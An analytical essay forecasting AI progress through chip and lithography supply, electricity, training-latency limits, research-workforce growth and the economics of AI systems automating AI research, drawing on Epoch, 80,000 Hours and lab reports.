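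Once AI can't take a larger share, its growth depends on new fabs and the machines inside them. 80,000 Hours suggests that ASML may be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, computing power would then grow

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56x a year.

A ninefold rise, which takes two years at 3x, would take 4.9 years.

### Testing the 20% figure

80,000 Hours bases the 20% on remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, and on a similar projection by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel said that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. Assuming a steady rise between those years gives:

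| Year | New machines | Total at year end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 275 | |
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 25% |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 23% |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 20% |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 18% |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 17% |

The number of machines therefore grows slightly less than 20% a year from 2029. Capacity grows faster than that because newer machines print faster, though Dylan Patel said he was ignoring such improvements for simplicity. If each machine delivered in 2030 did 50% more work than the average older one, capacity would grow 25% that year instead of 17%, the same as if 150 machines were delivered instead of 100.

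Buyers have good reason to pay for more EUV machines. By his estimate, the chips for one gigawatt (GW) of data centre capacity need about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole wafer. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so three and a half machines can supply one gigawatt a year. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. ASML could charge several times as much and its machines would still be a small part of the total cost. But higher spending would take a long time to increase production, because each machine combines four complex systems from specialised suppliers that haven't tried to expand on this scale.

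TSMC's own record gives a similar range. Its capital spending grew 15% a year while its wafer capacity grew 8%. Epoch calculated that raising spending growth to 50% a year might bring capacity growth to 27%. The 20% figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it isn't a hard limit. The rate at which chips improve matters just as much, and Epoch's 2024 model had the speed of new chips rising 44% a year:

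| Growth in chips | Improvement per chip | Growth in computing power | Time to grow ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 1.56x | 4.9 years |
| 27% | 30% | 1.65x | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 44% | 1.73x | 4.0 years |
| 27% | 44% | 1.83x | 3.6 years |

The higher rate may overstate progress here, because a chip can be faster simply by using more silicon, which doesn't help when wafers are scarce. Physical limits on chip design are further off. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that allows for at least another 50-fold improvement, which would take 15 years at 30% a year.

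These rates describe new chips, but laboratories also keep using old ones, so a slowdown in production would reach the laboratories gradually. Suppose production has been growing 2.5x a year and slows to 1.56x. If no chips retire, the installed total still grows 1.9x in the first year and 1.75x in the second. It reaches nine times its starting level in about four years, rather than the five it would take if the total grew 1.56x a year from the start.

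If growth in chip production slowed to 1.56x a year after 2028, there would still be enough chips for Epoch's 2e29 FLOP training run. Suppose the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.5x a year until the end of 2028, and production in 2029 was 1.56x that of 2028. The world would then have about 600 million by the end of 2029. Epoch calculated that the run needs almost 20 million, or about 3% of that total. If the run got only as much computation from each chip as xAI got from the 200,000 it used for Grok 4, it would need 80 million, or 13%.

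This is more supply than Epoch expected in 2024. It had assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with packaging and memory, but packaging then grew about 120% a year. Epoch did underestimate demand for logic wafers, assuming that data-centre chips would take about 20% of leading-edge wafers and considering a larger share only as an alternative scenario.

### How much electricity a run needs

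Epoch based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts (MW) in all. A 2e29 run is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a less precise number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

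27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW.

If the largest runs instead stay at around 100 days (Llama's took 72), the same calculation gives 12 GW. *AI in 2030* estimates about 10 GW by extending the 2.1x annual growth in the power that the largest runs use.

For comparison, the largest US power station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. In 2024 Epoch estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so a run of this size would probably need several sites.

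Epoch assumed, in estimating the supply, that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would get about 8 GW. Varying the assumptions gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

Epoch's central estimate already looks low. If OpenAI reaches the low double-digit gigawatts it plans for 2027, it alone will have more than a third of the capacity Epoch expected for all AI in the United States in 2030, though some of OpenAI's capacity may be abroad.

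### Grid delays and ways around them

80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 at current sales, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40%. If the increase is in computing power and energy efficiency keeps improving 28% a year, the share would be closer to a quarter, which would still require a huge number of new power plants.

Epoch's 2024 study found that new power plants in the US waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines took about ten years and often met political opposition, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Getting power from existing plants is hard too. When Amazon wanted to take 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 MW it already bought, arguing that the arrangement would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

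Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, and the US has expanded gas capacity rapidly before, adding a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010. But gas plants may need new pipelines, which can also take time and face opposition.

Cost is a much smaller obstacle. By Epoch's figures, a one-gigawatt gas plant costs about $0.9 billion, or $2.5 billion with carbon capture. That is 2% to 5% of the $50 billion that Dylan Patel gives for a gigawatt data centre. Epoch estimated that building and running the plants would add at most 20% to the cost of the chips. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of a given amount of computing was falling faster than the energy it required. Even at 40%, a company with valuable work for its chips would pay for electricity rather than leave them idle.

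Companies have already started to do this. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google had bought an energy company and was paying deposits on turbines. He expects chips to replace power as the main constraint. According to Stratechery, cloud companies that use TSMC's chips told its chief executive, C.C. Wei, that they had begun work on their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. Chips therefore seem to have overtaken electricity as the tighter constraint, reversing Epoch's 2024 ranking, at least for companies that planned early.

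### Training across several sites

Spreading a training run over several regions lets a company draw power from several grids. Developers already divide training data into batches and update the model's parameters only once per batch, so each site can process part of a batch and then exchange results with the others.

Epoch tested this with an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop linking data centres across the US. Exchanging results would take at least 0.11 seconds per batch because of the speed of light in fibre. A 300-day run could still fit about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens each, that is enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the size that Epoch judged feasible. Cable capacity sets a tighter limit of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, but companies can lay more fibre for a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

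The growth of RL should make this easier. *AI in 2030* points out that companies can generate training data at many sites, and most of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts that don't depend on one another.

### The latency wall

More chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers one after another, and the next batch can't start until the parameters have changed. The shortest possible run therefore lasts

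(*D* / *B*) × *n* × *t*,

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *B* the number of tokens in a batch, *n* the number of layers and *t* the minimum time a batch spends in each layer. This minimum is what Epoch calls the latency wall. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they barely improve each step.

A layer requires eight multiplications in sequence for each batch. Epoch estimated that each multiplication takes at least 14 microseconds, two thirds of which is communication between chips, so *t* is a little over 110 microseconds. If *t* is 120 microseconds and each batch has 60 million tokens, the largest model that a company could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take 230 million batches, leaving a tenth of a second for each, which is enough to pass through about 850 layers. The run would use 6e31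 FLOP.

In practice, a cluster that large also has to send data between servers, which raises *t* to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. Epoch's full range, 3e30 to 1e32, assumes that larger models can use larger batches. With batches fixed at 60 million tokens, the low end is 2e30.

The limit is lower for models that train on more data. At Nesov's 240 tokens per active parameter, a run of a given size uses 3.5 times as many tokens and a somewhat shallower model. If batch size stays fixed and depth still grows with the cube root of the parameter count, the limit falls about 3.5-fold, to roughly 6e29 FLOP at the low end. Larger batches, fewer layers or faster connections between servers would raise it. Without such changes, if the largest run reached 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2030 and kept growing 3x a year, it would reach the low-end limits of 6e29 to 3e30 between late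 2031 and mid-2033.

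## Human researchers and the rising cost of ideas

Growth in effective compute also depends on researchers finding better algorithms. AI companies have kept up rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency while hiring very quickly. If good ideas are getting harder to find, those gains will shrink once hiring slows, even if no researcher leaves.

### Why steady progress needs more people

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli's two examples from AI are removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between parameters and training data, as Chinchilla did. A developer who has already made both changes has to look for something harder. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute. In many sciences, people now receive their first patent later in life and work in larger teams.

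In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms, research effort was rising and research productivity was falling sharply.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much. The increase was spread over about 45 years, or 6% to 7% a year, which chip companies could manage. AI laboratories have been growing far faster. A recent estimate for OpenAI is 2.3x a year, which would make its workforce 18 times larger in three and a half years.

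### The Jones equation

Economists often describe this process with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

*dA/dt* = *δ* *R*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *dA/dt* is how fast it rises, and *R* is research effort, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers. *δ* is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent *λ*, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, a team of constant size could improve efficiency by the same percentage every year, but when *β* is positive, the team's percentage gains shrink over time.

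Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *g_A*:

*g_A* = *δ* *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

For *g_A* to stay constant, the top of the fraction has to grow exactly as fast as the bottom. If research effort grows at rate *g_R*, the top grows at *λg_R* and the bottom at *βg_A*. Setting them equal gives the long-run result:

*g_A* = (*λ/β*) *g_R*.

Efficiency can therefore keep growing exponentially only if research effort does too. If efficiency grows 3x a year and research effort 2.3x, *λ/β* is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3. The same calculation for Moore's law gives more than 5, because chip density grew much faster relative to research effort than efficiency does in this example. Tadepalli collected published estimates of the ratio, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21).

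Suppose that growth in the workforce halves on a logarithmic scale, from 2.3x to 1.5x a year. Growth in efficiency eventually halves too, from 3x to 1.7x a year. This takes years, because ideas become harder to find only as researchers use up the easier ones. The table assumes that *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.76, which fit the starting rates.

| Workforce growth per year | Efficiency growth after 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run | Total gain over 5 years |
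|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | 3x | 3x | 3x | 243-fold |
| 1.5x | 2.3x | 1.8x | 1.7x | 36-fold |
| None | 1.8x | 1.2x | 1x | 9-fold |

With a lower *λ* and the same ratio, the slowdown would take longer to appear. A hiring freeze in 2028 would therefore mainly lower forecasts for the 2030s.

### How fast the workforce has grown

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, or around 1.8x a year. Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled in size over the same period. By early 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026*.

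| Workforce | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, apparently 2023 | 375 to 770 | 2.1x within the year |
| Anthropic, apparently 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5x within the year |
| OpenAI, March 2025 to early 2026 | 3,000 to 4,500 | 1.5x in about a year |
| OpenAI, plan for 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 1.8x |

The first two rows come from The Information. Tadepalli cites higher estimates of the general trend, at 2.3x a year for OpenAI's staff and about 2.4x a year for AI laboratories since late 2022. OpenAI has recently grown more slowly. At 2.3x a year from March 2025, it would have had 6,900 employees in March 2026.

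These figures include everyone on the payroll, and many of the new employees don't do research. Sales and related roles are the largest category of job postings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, though postings show which roles a company wants to fill rather than whom it employs. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links OpenAI's hiring plan to its push to sell to businesses. Comparisons between companies are also difficult because many OpenAI employees have support roles whose equivalents at Google might not count as AI staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*.

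The number of researchers has therefore probably grown more slowly than total staff. If researchers fell from half of OpenAI's staff to a third while the company grew tenfold, their number rose only 6.7-fold. An estimate of *λ/β* based on total staff would then be too low, because a smaller increase in researchers produced the same gains.

It is also unclear whose work to count. Laboratories use ideas from universities and from each other, so *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts everyone in occupations relevant to AI research. That workforce is much larger than the laboratories' own, and a single company's hiring is weak evidence of how fast the wider workforce is growing.

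### How long hiring can continue

Extrapolating the laboratories' headcount growth soon gives absurd results. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates that OpenAI would have 37,000 employees in 2030 and 180,000 in 2033. Anthropic, which had been growing faster from a smaller base, would have 360,000 in 2030 and 9.4 million in 2033, more than the entire US technology industry employs.

The laboratories have been able to grow this quickly partly because they employ a rising share of the people who can do the work. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4x a year. Papers are only a rough guide to the number of capable researchers. But if the number of capable researchers also grows 1.4x a year and the laboratories' research staff grows 2.3x, the laboratories' share rises 1.6x a year. They would then employ every capable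 researcher in about six years if their share started at a hypothetical 5%, or in just under five years if it started at 10%.

Spending more on researchers would help only a little in the short run, because bidding for the same experienced people mostly moves them from one laboratory to another. OpenAI could afford to pay much more. Even if its 8,000 employees cost an average of $1 million each, the total would be $8 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026.

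Training new researchers takes too long to change this before 2030. A doctorate usually takes around five years, so most students who started one in 2026 will finish after the end of the decade. People who already work in physics, mathematics or software engineering can switch sooner, and higher pay should attract more of them. But *R* measures effective research effort, so if a laboratory doubles its research staff and the new researchers are half as productive as the existing ones, *R* rises only 1.5-fold.

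80,000 Hours thinks the workforce may need to double every one to three years to maintain progress. It expects growth to continue easily until the end of the decade and probably slow in the early 2030s. A 20-fold increase takes just over four years if the workforce doubles every year, but 13 years if it doubles every three. Without separate figures for research staff, forecasters can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

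### Experimental compute

Researchers also need compute to find out whether their ideas work. To test a new optimiser, for example, they might train two small models that differ only in the optimiser and compare the results. If the new optimiser helps, they repeat the test with larger models before risking it in an expensive training run. This experimental compute is separate from the compute that trains the final model or serves customers.

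In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress in their main model. *R* in the Jones equation is then the compute spent on experiments, and the number of researchers has no effect. They made this assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledge that it is contestable. It would be a good approximation if laboratories had far more promising ideas than they had the compute to test.

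The opposing view is that good researchers can make progress with fewer experiments. They can design tests more carefully, discard weak ideas before using any compute on them, and run small models to predict what will happen in large ones.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At *σ* = 0, a laboratory needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, so adding only one of them achieves nothing. When *σ* is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help up to a ceiling set by the amount of compute, and above 1 there is no ceiling. The table shows how much research effort increases if a laboratory adds researchers but no experimental compute, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

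| *σ* | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x |

An earlier model of AI in research, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed that *σ* was 1.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the two inputs are easy to substitute, laboratories should have responded by using much more compute per employee. In a simple version of the model, the relationship is

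ln(*K/H*) = *σ* ln(*w/r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* the number of employees, *w* the average wage and *r* the price of compute. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated that *σ* was 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory to use about 28% more compute per employee. This supports the view that researchers can economise on experiments.

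They then considered that researchers might need experiments close in size to the largest models. In that case, the relevant input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The price of a unit of compute fell, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

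Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but if its formula were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. Both estimates use total headcount, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

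The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. To avoid the bottleneck, laboratories would have to learn from experiments that keep getting smaller relative to their largest runs, not just from small ones. Suppose that training runs grow 4x a year and experimental compute only 2x. To run the same number of tests each year, a laboratory that now tests ideas at a thousandth the size of its largest run would have to use a two-thousandth next year and a four-thousandth the year after.

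There is some evidence that researchers can save compute by extrapolating from smaller or shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used hundreds of smaller models to choose the design of Chinchilla, and Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a long RL run from its first half. But in both cases the researchers were scaling up a method they already understood. Finding a new method may be harder if, like the transformer, it shows much less of its advantage at small scale. Researchers can therefore probably save a lot of compute on routine improvements, but are likely to need large experiments for some of the most valuable ones.

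AI companies could do much to settle the question by publishing how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running models for research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. With several years of these figures, Whitfill and Wu wouldn't have to assume that the share spent on experiments had stayed the same.

### Slower compute growth also slows algorithms

If experiments matter at all, a slowdown in compute reduces effective compute twice: training runs grow more slowly, and researchers find fewer ways to make them efficient. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give research effort two inputs, experimental compute *E* and labour *L*:

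*R* = *E*^(1 − *α*) *L*^*α*.

The weight *α* is the importance of labour. This formula assumes that *σ* is 1, halfway between the two camps. In the long run, efficiency then grows at

*g_A* = (*λ/β*) [(1 − *α*) *g_E* + *α* *g_L*],

where *g_E* and *g_L* are the growth rates of the two inputs. Suppose that experimental compute has been growing 4x a year, the workforce 2.3x and efficiency 3x. Growth in both experimental and training compute then falls to 2x, while hiring continues as before:

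| Weight on labour (*α*) | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only researchers matter) | 3x | 6x |
| 0.5 | 2.1x | 4.3x |
| 0 (only experiments matter) | 1.7x | 3.5x |

If workforce growth also halved, efficiency would grow 1.7x a year whatever the weight. Whitfill and colleagues think compute and hiring may well slow together, in which case it matters much less which one is the bottleneck.

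A laboratory could protect its research for a while by giving experiments a larger share of its compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments get a quarter of the combined compute for research and training. Doubling that share would make up for one year in which compute grew 2x instead of 4x, but would leave a third less for training.

Efficiency gains may also slow because some of them depend on the size of training runs. Both explanations account for the same past gains of 3x a year, so a forecaster who subtracts the full effect of each will predict too large a slowdown.

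80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. The Jones equation gives a similar answer. At 12x a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If compute growth fell from 4x to 1.56x a year, as it might with a shortage of lithography machines, and workforce growth fell in proportion, to 1.3x, efficiency would eventually grow 1.4x a year and effective compute 2.2x. Another 144-fold increase would then take just over six years, or a little over three if efficiency still grew 3x a year.

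## AI systems as research labour

Forecasts that progress will slow as hiring slows assume that only people do research. If AI systems can do it too, research labour could keep growing after the supply of new researchers runs out. A laboratory could run more copies of a model, and each improvement to the model would make every copy better at research. Extrapolating past trends could then underestimate future progress, because people did nearly all the research behind those trends.

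AI systems wrote most of the code at some laboratories in 2026. If that sped up research, the newest capability trends already include part of the effect. A forecaster who extends those trends and then adds extra progress for AI systems doing research would count that part twice.

### When progress sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI has to help AI research for progress to keep speeding up even if staff and compute stop growing. They describe each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For example, if 1% more research effort makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5.

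Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, affects its own rate of improvement, *dA/dt*, through two feedback loops. Past discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress sustains its own acceleration when the two strengths add up to more than one:

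*s* + *λec* > 1.

Here *s* is the elasticity of *dA/dt* to *A* itself, *λ* its elasticity to research effort, *e* the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and *c* the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The threshold is one because the growth rate of efficiency is *dA/dt* divided by *A*. If *A* rises by 1% and *dA/dt* by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

In the Jones equation *s* equals 1 − *β*, where *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Substituting this gives

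(*λ/β*) × *e* × *c* > 1.

The first term, the return to research, is the long-run ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research effort. This ratio is lower when ideas are harder to find, and AI then has to contribute more.

### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. Strictly, they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so one point is one unit of log capability. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute would, so *c* is 6.5. If effective compute grows 12x a year, the score should then rise by 6.5 × ln 12 = 16 points a year, which is close to the recent trend of about 15.5 points a year since April 2024.

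For the return to research, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The condition is then

*e* > 1 / 6.5 = 0.15.

A model that scores one ECI point higher therefore has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

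If staff and compute stop growing, AI has to supply the whole yearly tripling of research effort, an increase of ln 3, or 1.1, in the natural log of effort. Tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points to the ECI, so each point has to raise the log of effort by 1.1 / 7.1, or about 0.15.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed return to research. The published estimates that Tadepalli collected, which differ in the field they cover and in what they count as research input, give other thresholds:

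| Source of the estimate | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 1 | 15% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 12% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 8% |

The range around the estimate for language models puts its threshold between 5% and 14%. The return could also be lower than estimates from past data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than 3x a year and efficiency isn't keeping up, the return has fallen below one.

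The value of 6.5 is less certain when compute does not grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. If this holds, better algorithms raise capability less without more compute, and AI has to add more than 15% per point.

### The estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI currently adds about 9% per point. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The calculation spreads this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when the benefits of AI for engineers were still in doubt, and Opus 4.8:

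4^(1/16) = 1.09.

With a return to research of 1, the loop through AI would have a strength of 6.5 × ln 4 / 16 = 0.56. If a laboratory's staff and compute stopped growing, the loop would make up for just over half of the lost growth in research effort.

The calculation combines a survey about one model with the score of another, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. In one estimate they cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)). Research effort then rises by 3% per point, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19.

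However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's staff surveys put the gain in coding at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. If the company's models improved at the public rate of 15.5 points a year, they gained nine points over those seven months. The increase is then ln(4 / 1.25) / 9 = 0.13 per point, close to the threshold of 0.15. This figure would be lower if Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster than the public trend, and METR's measurements inside the company suggest that they did.

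### What the laboratories have measured

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Staff also struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, doing it ten times faster makes the engineer only 1.8 times as productive.

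Anthropic also rates how much of its research and development Claude can do, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

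Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted them by the time staff spend on each, according to Tadepalli. It hasn't published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check whether the hardest parts of research are among those Claude leads. It acknowledges in its announcement that its own models made the ratings. A rise from 1% to 26% also doesn't show how much faster research became, because a person may still have to choose the project, wait for an experiment to finish and decide whether to believe the result.

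OpenAI has made the broader claim that its best internal model can do the work of a research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) defines this as completing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

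Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and objected that Anthropic's risk report had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

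### Reaching a goal and choosing one

Controlled tests show a large difference between how well AI systems carry out research and how well they decide what to do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. However, the goal and the checks are fixed in advance, and the starting program leaves more room for improvement than usual.

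To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This sample favoured the model, since it included only moments when the human did badly. In 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

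Claude has also run a whole project. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

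Findings from outside researchers are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in judgement and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated AI research, partly because almost all of it depends on what companies choose to release.

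### Whether compute would hold AI researchers back

In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. The main objection is that even excellent AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How serious the objection is depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. If the two start out equally important and compute stays fixed, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most

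2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

| *σ* | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.87 | 100x |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that adding labour alone could speed up progress by at most around 6x. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a laboratory's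 best instead of its average.

Davidson also expects experiments to need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of capability. He considers the objection that tests have to grow along with the largest models, and replies that the largest runs grew much faster than the world's compute over the past decade. The world's compute therefore allowed fewer tests close to their size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

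That history is weaker evidence than Davidson suggests, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for a shortage of large experiments. His other main argument is that a limit below 10x is implausible, but he bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, not on measurements. He thinks *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly slow the early stages. But he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, on existing hardware, at only 10% to 40%.

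Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute to judge whether AI can make up for slower hiring. Even a limit of 6x would leave AI a lot of room to replace missing researchers, though too little for an explosion.

### Enough AI researchers, able to do enough of the work

AI systems that do research also need compute to run on. Tadepalli therefore argues that a software intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, since otherwise the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. It also has to do each task with less compute, or a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't run more of these systems.

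He calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both have to exceed one. The return for efficiency is its yearly growth divided by the growth in research staff, both on a logarithmic scale:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, using METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. Tadepalli infers from these that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still done by people. This assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Much research is harder to specify and check than METR's tasks, so the estimate is probably too favourable.

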